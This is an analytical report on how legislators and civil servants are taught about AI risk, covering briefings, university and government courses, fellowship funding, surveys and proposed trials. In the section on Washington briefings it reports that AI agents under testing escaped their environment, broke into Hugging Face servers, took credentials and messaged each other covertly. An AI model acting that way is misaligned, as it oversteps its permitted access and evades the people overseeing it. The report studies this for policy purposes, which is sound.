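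The briefings were only part of the reason members joined. García Martínez writes that existing supporters recruited colleagues, that constituents wrote to their MPs through ControlAI's website, and that sexualised deepfakes had made AI harder to ignore. Some members joined without any contact with the group. Dividing the number of supporters by the number of briefings therefore does not give a success rate.

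### Closed briefings in Washington

In the United States, AI companies were giving Congress private briefings on frontier models before the incidents of summer 2026. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) describes two separate classified sessions for committee staff in April. They covered recent models, their implications for the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and Chinese efforts to copy American AI. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos Preview model from public release because the model could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws.

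These sessions came much closer to the subject of catastrophic misuse than anything in the published boot camp agendas. The speakers knew their own models in detail and had a commercial interest in how Congress regulated them, and outsiders can't check how candid they were.

By September, anyone briefing legislators on loss of control could cite a real, well-known break-in as well as laboratory studies. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity research had escaped their controlled environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time* describes how the agents got into dozens of servers, took data and credentials, and passed messages to each other through an improvised system.

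Senator Bernie Sanders invited colleagues from both parties to a private briefing on 16 September. The session was planned to last an hour, with nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta speaking, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026). The speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for more caution about AI; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Sanders wrote in his letter to colleagues that "Congress needs serious discussions about this issue", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

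Hinton said legislators had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, which cited NBC News. He compared the Hugging Face break-in to a "little Chernobyl" and said that AI was now designing better AI. NDTV Profit and Mint report that he gave the one-year warning inside the briefing, while Fourlis (2026), in the Greek report *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, says he gave it on the way out.

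The invitation counts as explicit coverage, since Sanders described the subject as the "extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity". The meeting was closed, and most of what the public knows about it comes from remarks to reporters. There is no public record of how long Cotra spent on the details of the break-in, what members asked or how many came. The time spent on the break-in matters because a technical account of how the agents got out would have taught legislators something different from an hour on when superintelligence might arrive.

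The reactions don't show what members learned either. Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu* reported that Sanders said afterwards he sensed growing urgency in Congress. But he had called the meeting and was already planning a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, according to Semafor. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, said that humans should control AI, not the reverse. He and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to slow down, pause or shut down dangerous systems. Their cooperation is evidence that concern about loss of control exists in both parties, but not that the briefing caused this concern.

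METR also gave the Senate its views on the Hugging Face incident, patterns in the risks from AI agents across the industry, and how to anticipate future incidents. This was closer to the technical teaching in BlueDot's first unit than to Hinton's warning, and may be more useful to staff who have to turn general alarm into a rule about testing.

### Small audiences with influence over the law

Measured by people reached, specialist teaching is a very small part of what officials learn about AI. BlueDot has trained more than 5,000 professionals since 2022, but that figure covers all its courses and includes people who work at AI companies. ControlAI had briefed just over 200 parliamentarians in a little more than a year. By comparison, GSA had up to 14,000 registrations in 2024 alone, and the United Arab Emirates made one introductory course compulsory for 54,000 employees.

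The gap narrows when measured in hours of teaching, because a few hundred officials on long courses could receive about as much as thousands who sign up for a webinar. If a tenth of BlueDot's 5,000 students were officials and each spent 25 hours on a course, they would have had 12,500 hours of teaching between them. GSA's 14,000 registrations would amount to 14,000 hours if each was for a one-hour class. The tenth is only a guess, and the BlueDot hours would be spread over several years.

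A stronger reason to take small numbers seriously is that even one legislator can try to change the law. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill in the British Parliament, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. It was a private member's bill, though, and such bills rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time. Since Sobel didn't write the text, the bill shows that a legislator was willing to sponsor the idea, but not that he could draft a workable ban.

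If a bill like Sobel's passed, officials would have to decide which AI systems counted as superintelligent and what evidence a developer had to produce. A 45-minute briefing on extinction would not help them much with these decisions. They would need to know how evaluations work and how to read a system card. BlueDot teaches both in its first unit, but the published courses for civil servants barely cover them.

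## Who decides which risks are taught

Congress, GSA and three universities each had a chance to include biological weapons or loss of control in the federal AI series of 2024. Congress wrote the list of topics, GSA divided the classes into tracks, and the universities supplied the lecturers. Donors and companies had no visible part in that series, but they help pay for other courses and often send speakers. Published documents show fairly well who took part in each course, but rarely who suggested or rejected a topic.

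### From the statute to the lecture

The AI Training Act left most choices to officials. In 2024, GSA gave each of the three tracks to a different university, and each university taught what it already knew best.

| Track | University partner | Its speciality | Examples of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | George Washington University Law School | Government procurement law | "Buying AI: Government Contracts 101"; "Compliance with AI-Related Regulations" |
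| Technical | Stanford HAI | AI research across many disciplines | "Building and Training Foundation Models"; "Generative AI Fairness" |
| Leadership and policy | Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy | The effects of digital technology on society | "AI Foundations for Decision Makers"; "AI Auditing" |

The law school's track taught every kind of risk as a procurement question. It covered national security through the special requirements for security agencies' purchases, and ethics through how to acquire AI responsibly. A procurement lawyer who teaches about risk will naturally explain which rules and contract terms reduce it.

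Stanford taught its own research. Its scholars coined the term "foundation model", which is in the titles of three of the eight technical classes, and one of those three covered HELM, which Stanford also developed. Stanford HAI had taught six classes in 2023, so it had two more hours to fill in 2024. It attributed the increase to the "rising importance of policy-relevant topics" and gave as examples models that handle images as well as text and cheaper ways to train language models. Catastrophic misuse was not among its examples. This explanation is the clearest record of a choice in the series, but the institute developed the training with GSA and OMB, so the choice may not have been Stanford's alone.

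Princeton's opening class taught decision-makers to tell misleading claims about AI from real advances. Arvind Narayanan, the centre's director, co-wrote a book on that subject, published the same month. The skill helps officials resist vendors' sales pitches. It could also make them more sceptical of warnings about superintelligence, whether or not those warnings are justified.

The same statute could have produced a different series with different partners. A school of public health with biosecurity specialists might have used an hour on "the risks posed by AI" to discuss engineered pathogens. GSA described the universities' qualifications but not why it chose them over others. The Wilson Center, a foreign-policy research institute, was also a partner but had no track of its own, which may be one reason there was no class on competition with China.

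Convenience probably explains part of this. Stanford had already taught the series for two years, its lecturers had material ready, and GSA had an annual deadline to meet. Once GSA had picked a law school, a computer science institute and a centre on technology and society, the series could omit catastrophic risk without anyone deciding to exclude it.

### Money and speakers at Stanford's boot camp

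Congressional staff have to disclose trips that outside groups pay for, so the boot camp is better documented than most courses. Stanford HAI paid for flights from Washington, a hotel in Palo Alto and meals, while staff paid only for their own transport to and from the airport in Washington. In answers to participants' practical questions, included in its 2023 filing, the institute explained that paying for that ride would have started a 72-hour time limit under ethics rules, and the programme already filled all 72 hours. The organisers couldn't add a day, so to add a subject they had to shorten or remove something else.

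The filing gives less detail on where the institute got the money. According to Best of AI's *Stanford University just schooled Congress on AI*, the main funder in 2023 was the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a charity that supports uses of AI for the public good. Russell Wald, who then ran the institute's policy work, reportedly said his division did not take corporate funding. *Stanford hosts an intensive AI boot camp for congressional staffers* gives the same account of the foundation's role, but both articles look like machine-generated summaries of one news story, so they count as a single source.

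Wald's assurance covered only his division. Stanford HAI's *2023 Annual Report* (2023) has a section on a Corporate Members Program, and Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn and the AI company Inflection, also supported the institute. A division that takes no company money can still belong to an institute that wants good relations with companies. Wald has since become executive director of the entire institute, so his 2023 statement doesn't establish who paid for the 2026 boot camp.

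Industry's role in the programme went beyond the one panel on business, and some of the industry speakers also advised the institute. In 2023 James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, joined the first evening's talk on where AI was heading. He also sat on the institute's advisory council, as did the venture capitalist on the business panel. Jack Clark of Anthropic co-chaired the committee behind the AI Index, Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field.

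The 2026 booklet from Stanford HAI shows similar ties. One of the professors teaching the class on chips was also a consulting chief scientist for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many of the world's most advanced chips. John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford who chairs Google's parent company, was a speaker for the closing talk. Fei-Fei Li, the institute's founding director, runs her own AI company and was due to share the main dinner with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Stanford HAI listed these ties in the speakers' biographies, so participants could take them into account.

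Huang's company, Nvidia, has a direct interest in what congressional staff write. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* describes the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. The bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, had joined Senator Elizabeth Warren in raising concerns about Nvidia's relationship with China. A dinner on "U.S.-led Innovation" gave Huang a good opportunity to present his side to people who work on such bills. The agenda doesn't show whether he would discuss chip exports.

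But he can't have caused the gap on catastrophic risk, because the 2022 agenda had it too. Industry speakers also have different interests and views. The programme has included both Nvidia, which earns more when more people build AI, and Anthropic, which has warned about severe risk since its founding. The number of company speakers is therefore a poor guide to how much staff hear about catastrophic risk.

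Outsiders could check what was said on the companies' panel more easily than what was taught in the professors' classes. In 2023 the institute planned to admit journalists only to the panel on business and the final dinner. It held everything else under the Chatham House Rule, which allows people to repeat what they heard but not to reveal who said it.

Wald gave his reasons for the programme's breadth in an interview with VentureBeat before the 2023 event. Staff usually have to apply, and he wanted a mix of parties, chambers and policy areas. "You don't want everyone coming from the Senate Intelligence Committee, right?" he said. He argued that AI was going to affect health care and labour, so people who were not technologists needed to understand it. An organiser who recruits generalists has good reason to schedule classes on hospitals, schools and jobs, regardless of who funds the travel.

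He also contrasted Stanford with Microsoft, whose ultimate aim is to make products that sell. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because a university has interests too, such as public funding for its research.

### Courses with company backing

Apolitical launched its Government AI Campus in July 2023 with support from the Rockefeller Foundation and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. The campus aims to prepare one million public servants for AI. Apolitical opens its progress report with a forecast that generative AI could bring governments $1.75 trillion a year in productivity gains, and warns that unprepared governments will miss "a generational prosperity opportunity".

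This message suits Google, which sells AI tools to governments, but it also suits governments that want to save money and officials who are tired of paperwork. Stanford, not Google, supplied the lectures for one of the main courses. GSA's series and the UN Development Programme's course also left out catastrophic risk, and neither shows any sign of Google funding, so Apolitical might have left it out even without Google.org's support.

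Google.org may have had more effect on how many people took the courses than on what they taught. Few training providers could afford to offer free courses in 11 languages without a sponsor. A company can influence which risks are taught without changing a syllabus, by paying to bring one it already likes to many more people.

OpenAI has a more direct commercial interest. In August 2025 it offered ChatGPT Enterprise to federal agencies for $1 each for a year, including introductory training for employees. A company that hopes its customers will later pay full price has a reason to make them comfortable with the product. OMB had told agencies four months earlier that training increases AI adoption, so both OpenAI and the government already wanted training that would encourage employees to use AI. Whoever wrote it, a lesson on using ChatGPT at work would have little reason to cover the risk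 of AI helping someone make a pathogen.

### Fellows in congressional offices

Philanthropists who worry about catastrophic risk have supported people, such as fellows in Congress, more visibly than courses for officials. A fellow who spends a year in a senator's office can answer colleagues' questions about AI every day, while the boot camp has about 20 hours of sessions. Fellows are therefore a kind of teacher, but there is no agenda showing what they teach.

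In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings for Fortune. Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI and worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently presented a plan to license AI.

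Politico described a network pushing Washington to focus on AI's long-term risks. Critics feared this would distract Congress from more immediate rules to restrict technology companies. Lazzaro wrote that the organisation was "covertly wielding influence", but explained that the arrangement was legal because a 1970 law lets non-profits pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies.

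The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the fellowship at the centre of the dispute. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the criticism the following month in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Open Philanthropy had incubated the programme and given almost $3 million for the 2022 class, but he said he had run it independently from the start. Horizon takes no policy positions, he said, and refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence particular policies. Fellows and host offices choose each other and decide together what to work on.

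He also said that Horizon fellows get about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, on how policy is made, who the main players are and how to write for policymakers. By this account, the course is mainly about Washington, not AI risk. The fellows' projects ranged from auditing AI tools for equity to studying biotechnology research in Russia, and one fellow helped run the government's programme for free Covid tests.

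Zwetsloot's reply addresses the charge that donors give instructions, but it is less convincing on how donors influence advice by choosing which specialists to fund. Most of the fellows he recruited had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology. If a donor pays for such specialists to work in Congress, congressional offices will get more advice on those subjects than on, say, housing. A donor worried about engineered pathogens can draw attention to them by funding biologists, without telling them what to say. Still, a senator's office has to agree to take the fellow, and it can ignore the advice.

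Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young led the Senate's working group on AI, which organised the 2023 forum on "doomsday scenarios" but opened its 2024 roadmap with AI's benefits. The roadmap's introduction is weak evidence about the advice that senators received, because many people contribute to such a document. Still, if the fellows had controlled the group's agenda, one might expect the roadmap to raise severe harm sooner.

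The programme has continued, with much larger grants. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists a 2023 grant of $11.8 million from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, who are also behind Open Philanthropy. The other grants it lists for that year total $140,000. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its donors span the ideological spectrum. That may be true, but nearly all the grant money listed for 2023 came from Good Ventures. Another $6.5 million came in 2022 through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on gifts for wealthy donors, so the public can't tell who chose to give it.

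About two years after Politico's article, the Washington Examiner gave a fuller account of where the fellows went. By then Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republican congressional offices, six with Democratic ones, and others in the White House and the Departments of Defense and Commerce. One fellow worked on catastrophic misuse at the Commerce Department bureau that controls exports, studying whether export controls could reduce combined AI and biological risks.

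Senator Banks, the sponsor of the GAIN AI Act, had also hosted a fellow. His office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. The timing suggests the fellow may have done so, but Banks could easily have written the same bill without a fellow, since many Republicans favoured tighter controls on chip exports to China for military reasons.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the newspaper that the AI industry was placing its own staff in Congress to write new rules, and called this a conflict of interest. That description fits a fellow who came from OpenAI and might go back, but it fits the funding less well, since fundsforNGOs reports that Horizon says it takes no corporate or government money. A person close to Horizon said that the fellows held a wide range of views. Some fellows have published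 essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

Recruitment continued in 2026 despite the criticism. A notice at Rutgers invited applications from people who could start full-time work by August 2027, with no policy experience required. Horizon had also added a part-time online programme running from September to May. According to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026), it is for mid-career professionals, graduate students, professors and experienced policy staff who want to move into AI. Some of these staff may already advise legislators.

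Outside funding for experts in Congress extends beyond AI safety. TechCongress, a non-profit, has placed 140 technologists in congressional offices. Its founder, a former House aide, modelled it on a fellowship that brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) describes a fellow who hoped to work on consumer protection but ended up in the Speaker's office, where she worked on broadband and competition law. Her experience supports Zwetsloot's point that host offices, rather than funders, decide much of what a fellow does.

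Horizon's spending was also small compared with the industry's spending on lobbying. It spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organisation, while Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to Lazzaro. But the lobbying covered all of the companies' interests, and Horizon's fellows worked inside the offices that lobbyists visit.

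### Politics, demand and the supply of teachers

A new administration can change a course without issuing instructions about its topics. The 2024 federal series came from GSA's Technology Transformation Services. FedScoop's *GSA announces a fresh cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows* reports that the Trump administration closed 18F, a team of technologists at GSA, and in early 2025 dismissed some of the innovation fellows whom GSA places in agencies. GSA later announced 17 new fellows for 2026. An office losing technical staff might well rerun old recordings, as GSA did in 2025. The cuts may therefore have preserved the 2024 syllabus as much as the new policy changed it, though it isn't clear how many of the people who ran the training left.

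Attendees influence courses too. When Apolitical asked 625 public servants in January 2025 what would make them more confident about AI, 39% chose training on how to use it and on its limits, and 29% chose guidelines for using it responsibly and safely. A provider that wants high attendance will respond to answers like these. But people can't ask for a subject they have never heard of, and officials asked what would make them more confident are likely to choose practical help over a class on engineered pathogens.

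A busy organiser can also save days of work by reusing an old course description, as in Stanford HAI's *2025 Congressional Boot Camp on AI* (2025). If the first version leaves out catastrophic risk, later versions will too until someone adds it. This can't be the whole explanation at Stanford, because the institute found time to add classes on energy, robotics and AI agents.

Providers may also struggle to find teachers. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that when he recruited for a think tank in 2019, people who understood the technology usually had no policy experience, so it was often easier to hire policy specialists and teach them the basics of AI. A small training firm would probably have the same difficulty staffing a class on frontier models, and could teach privacy law far more cheaply. Stanford had plenty of qualified people, so the shortage doesn't excuse every provider.

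The people who know the newest models best often work for the companies that build them. An organiser who wants an expert on dangerous capabilities may have to invite someone whose employer has money at stake. An independent academic would avoid that problem but might have had much less access to unreleased models.

### What could prove a sponsor's influence

The documents on these courses show that sponsors had opportunities to influence a course and that some courses suit their sponsors' interests, but none contains a request from a sponsor to add or remove a topic. The match with sponsors' interests is weaker evidence of influence than it may seem, because sponsors choose what to support. Google.org would probably back a course on using AI even if it never commented on the lessons, and Open Philanthropy would probably back experts on AI and biotechnology.

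Catastrophic risk is missing from the published descriptions of a government series, a university boot camp whose main sponsor is reportedly a charitable foundation, and an online campus that Google.org supports. No single kind of sponsor can explain all three omissions. All three programmes have Stanford lecturers and an audience of generalists, and either fact is a simpler explanation.

Better evidence would come from contracts, grant agreements and early drafts of a syllabus. If GSA's files contained a draft with a class on biological weapons and a later email asking Stanford to drop it, that would settle the question for that class. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request such records from GSA. It does not cover Congress or private universities, but GSA's files would include letters it received from Stanford. Even a complete set of emails would not show whether an organiser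 never proposed a topic because they guessed that a sponsor, or a new administration, wouldn't like it.

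## What surveys and experiments show about officials and warnings of risk

Researchers' emails to state legislators, questionnaires for local officials and experiments on the public provide some evidence of how officials react to warnings about AI, which agendas and funding records can't show. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned officials to courses with and without material on frontier risk, so the effect of such teaching has to be inferred from studies of other questions.

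### An email experiment with state legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested what gets American state legislators to pay attention to AI policy. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 legislative offices, sending each office one of six messages at random. Some messages told a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control messages only described the think tank. Each message also presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics.

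The competition story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China. The ethics story was about Robert Williams, who was wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. All the emails invited legislators to a webinar on AI that December. Schiff and Schiff tracked who clicked the links and who registered for or attended the webinar.

Engagement was 34% higher than in the control group among offices that received a story, and 28% higher among those that received expert information. These are relative increases, so if 5% of control offices had responded, for example, a 34% increase would bring the share to 6.7%, or 17 more offices in every thousand. The researchers concluded that stories worked as well as expert information, even on such a technical subject.

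The choice between competition and ethics made no detectable difference. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that this was true regardless of party. The experiment therefore doesn't support the expectation that Republicans will ignore an invitation about wrongful arrests, or that Democrats will ignore one about China.

None of the messages was about engineered pathogens or AI that escapes human control. A warning about either might attract fewer legislators than the story about Williams, because his arrest had already happened and state legislatures make rules for the police. In 2021, legislators warned about loss of control would have had to accept a forecast about systems that nobody had built. A repeat of the experiment after the Hugging Face break-in could turn out differently.

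Legislatures with more staff and money responded more, as did legislators in states that had not yet passed a law on AI. Schiff and Schiff couldn't assign these conditions at random, so other differences between the states may explain the stronger responses. They also measured only attention. Clicks on a webinar link are useful evidence for someone trying to fill a class, but they don't measure what a legislator would understand or believe afterward.

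*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey that grew out of the same campaign. It was answered by 129 legislative offices in 44 states, about 2% of those invited. Asked to choose between two statements, 73% agreed that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, and the rest that the risks would not be too difficult to address. Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) gave similar answers. But respondents may have taken "social and ethical risks" to mean anything from biased hiring software to a catastrophe, and with so low a response rate, they may also have been unusually interested in AI.

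When asked whom to listen to, Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, but both parties on average ranked academics second out of seven groups for advice on ethical and social questions. A university would therefore have been more acceptable to both parties than a company as a teacher on those questions, at least in the winter of 2021–22.

### What local officials expected from AI

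An earlier survey, described in *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2021), asked officials whether they approved of uses such as self-driving vehicles and automated surgery. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, asked about a much wider range of effects. They surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in spring 2022, about six months before ChatGPT was released, and another 504 about six months after. CivicPulse, a non-profit survey organisation, drew both samples at random from its list of officials in places with more than 1,000 residents.

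The officials said how they expected AI to change their communities and the country between 2025 and 2050. The table combines both years. Each official saw only some of the items, so each percentage is based on part of the sample.

| Expected effect of AI | Share of officials |
|---|---|
| More surveillance | 83% |
| More misinformation | 69% |
| Weaker data security | 64% |
| More innovation | 62% |
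| More political polarisation | 59% |
| A higher probability of war between great powers | 56% |
| Weaker American democracy | 53% |
| Better local transport and infrastructure | 51% |

The survey's question about war comes closest to catastrophic risk, and would count as an explicit mention if it appeared in a session description. More than half of these officials thought AI would make such a war more likely, and about a quarter said they didn't know, one of the highest rates in the survey. None of the published class descriptions from GSA or Stanford mentions this risk. The main results include no question on loss of control or AI-designed weapons, so they don't show whether local officials had thought about either.

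More educated officials were slightly less worried about war and slightly more worried about surveillance. Concern about war fell by 0.07 points on a five-point scale with each step up in education, which is too little to matter in practice. This is evidence against the idea that more schooling alone would make officials fear the largest harms more, though a degree in law or business doesn't provide specific training in AI.

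Just over half of the officials (54%) said they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI. But 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. People have little reason to train for decisions they don't expect to make, which may help explain why so many officials can feel uninformed without demanding training. Hatz and colleagues didn't ask which subjects the officials felt uninformed about, so the 54% figure is no more evidence for a class on frontier risk than for one on procurement.

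Between the two surveys, support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. Among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%, and among Democrats from 75% to 84%. Expectations about AI's effects changed little, and none of those changes was statistically significant. If ChatGPT made officials more willing to regulate, it apparently didn't make them more pessimistic about what AI would do. Support may have risen because AI had gone from a distant technology to a product that officials' constituents used, but other events that year could also have contributed.

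Support for regulation can rise a great deal within a year while beliefs about risk stay the same. A rise in support after a course or briefing would therefore be poor evidence that officials had learned anything about the risks.

CivicPulse surveyed different people each year, so the figures can't show how any one official's views changed. The samples leaned slightly towards larger, more Democratic and better-educated places. Hatz and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to state or federal policymakers, who deal with AI developers far more often than local officials do. The second survey ended in June 2023, before the Bletchley summit.

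### Whether warnings of extinction reduce other worries

Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. All were members of the public recruited through Prolific, a commercial survey platform. The participants in the February and June 2024 experiments were American, and half of those in the May experiment were British.

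Three groups of participants each saw five headlines with short introductions. The headlines were about existential risk for one group, immediate harms for another and AI's benefits for the third. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

Participants then rated statements about each kind of outcome. Hoes and Gilardi looked at three ratings: whether AI was capable of causing the outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. If reading about existential risk distracted people from immediate harms, those who had read about it would rate immediate harms lower than those who had read nothing.

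The table shows the difference between those two groups. The adjusted p-value accounts for the large number of tests, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

| Rating | Experiment and scale | Difference from control | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
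| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of immediate harm mostly stayed level or rose slightly. Every group rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

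Only one result, from May, suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. People who had read about it rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement in June with a larger sample and found a small, insignificant difference in the other direction, so chance is the most likely explanation for the May result. However, the June participants were all American, so there could still be an effect among British people.

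The rating scales also limit what the experiments can show about priorities. A participant can give both deepfakes and extinction a ten without choosing between them. The first two experiments included rankings, which come closer to a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi based their main conclusion on the ratings. Participants also rated the impact of existential and immediate harms about equally. They may not have seen extinction as much worse than lost jobs, or they may have been unable to express the difference on a scale that stopped at ten.

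Unlike participants in the experiments, officials have to choose which risks to work on. A senator's aide may worry as much about biased benefit systems after a lecture on superintelligence as before it, but still have time to draft only one bill. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes a similar distinction. It accepts the experiments as evidence that warnings of catastrophic risk don't simply distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

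It is also unclear how far results about the public apply to officials, because different groups can respond very differently to the same statement about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) includes figures from two surveys that used the same wording. In a July 2023 poll commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, which advocates stricter rules on AI, 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in a student survey the next year. Legislators could differ just as much from either group.

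Reading five headlines is also a much weaker treatment than taking a six-week course. Repeated exposure might cause distraction that a few minutes of reading did not, or it might just as well make people better at keeping several risks in mind.

### Surveys of officials in 2026

The most relevant recent survey is of current and former national security practitioners. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, carried it out with support from the Future of Life Institute, Max Tegmark's campaign group. The project was meant to record practitioners' views on timelines, thresholds and the probability of losing control of AI (Tkeshelashvili, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*). Few other surveys of policy professionals deal directly with loss of control.

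The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of its 111 respondents thought the risk of AI causing a catastrophe was at or above the highest level they would accept in trying to lead the world in AI. Those who thought it was above that level presumably want a change of course, while those who thought it was at that level may still accept it. Respondents included former under secretaries and retired senior officers, who can speak more freely than people in office but no longer make the decisions. Even a perfectly random sample of 111 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

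The sponsor's interest is a reason to look closely at the wording of the questions, but not to dismiss the answers. If the answers are roughly representative, many national security professionals already take catastrophic risk seriously, and a course for them could spend less time on why it matters and more on what to do about it. The survey doesn't establish that training contributed to their concern, since they could have learned about the risk from classified briefings, their own work or the news.

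Other surveys from 2026 reached people currently in government, but their published results are mainly about using or regulating AI:

| Survey | Who answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Penta Group | 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff | 27% said AI informed their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025 |
| CNCT Capitol Pulse | Congressional aides | 57% wanted a combination of federal and state rules on AI |
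| Gongwer-Werth | 40 members of Ohio's legislature | Most used AI in their work as legislators |

In the Penta figures, which Hawkins (2026) reported in *AI use surges among policymakers*, AI is on a par with experts and web searches as a source of opinion. Some officials may therefore be learning about AI's risks from a chatbot, and no syllabus or agenda would record what it told them. The survey of aides in the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) covers which level of government should act, but not which harms it should prevent. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) found widespread use of AI among the state's lawmakers and confusion about how to regulate it and who should do so.

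There is less evidence on what training officials want. Apolitical's January 2025 poll of public servants is still one of the clearer results, but Apolitical asked them what would make them more confident, not what they would need to know in an emergency.

### What a decisive trial would measure

Hatz and colleagues called for research on how training programmes and expert panels affect officials' readiness to deal with AI. Their own survey included a small experiment that measured officials' view of AI's overall effect by 2100, but a treatment within a questionnaire is much shorter than a course. ControlAI reported what lawmakers did after its briefings, but had no comparison group to show what they would have done anyway. A before-and-after survey at a public event has a similar weakness, because people who attend a talk on existential risk may already be inclined to change their minds.

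A trial could avoid these problems by giving two groups of officials the same course except for a few hours, which one group would spend on frontier risk and the other on a subject such as procurement. Researchers would assign officials to the groups at random, preferably by whole office rather than individually, since colleagues talk about their classes. They would test everyone before the course, just after it and again some months later.

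The knowledge test should have questions with agreed answers. An official might have to explain what a model's high score on a virology test does and doesn't show, or find the relevant result in a system card. Both groups would also answer questions about privacy and procurement, to show how much less officials learned about those subjects because of the hours spent on frontier risk.

Beliefs are harder to score because nobody knows the true probability of a catastrophe. Researchers can instead measure calibration, meaning how well people's stated probabilities match what happens. Officials could give probabilities for events that will be settled within six months, such as whether a developer will report that a new model has passed a certain danger threshold. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event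 happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)<sup>2</sup>

An official who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a lower average is better. A course that only frightened people would push their forecasts up without improving their scores. Scores on forecasts about the next six months would show whether someone had learned to weigh evidence about AI, though a good score wouldn't prove good judgement about extinction.

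In the test case, each official could receive a fictional developer's report and have an hour to advise a minister. Some reports would contain a real warning sign, and others an alarming number with an innocent explanation. Both kinds are needed because an official who recommends a halt every time would otherwise look well trained. Assessors who didn't know which course an official had taken would grade the advice. A further case, about a benefits system that treats one group unfairly, would test for distraction by looking at a decision instead of a rating.

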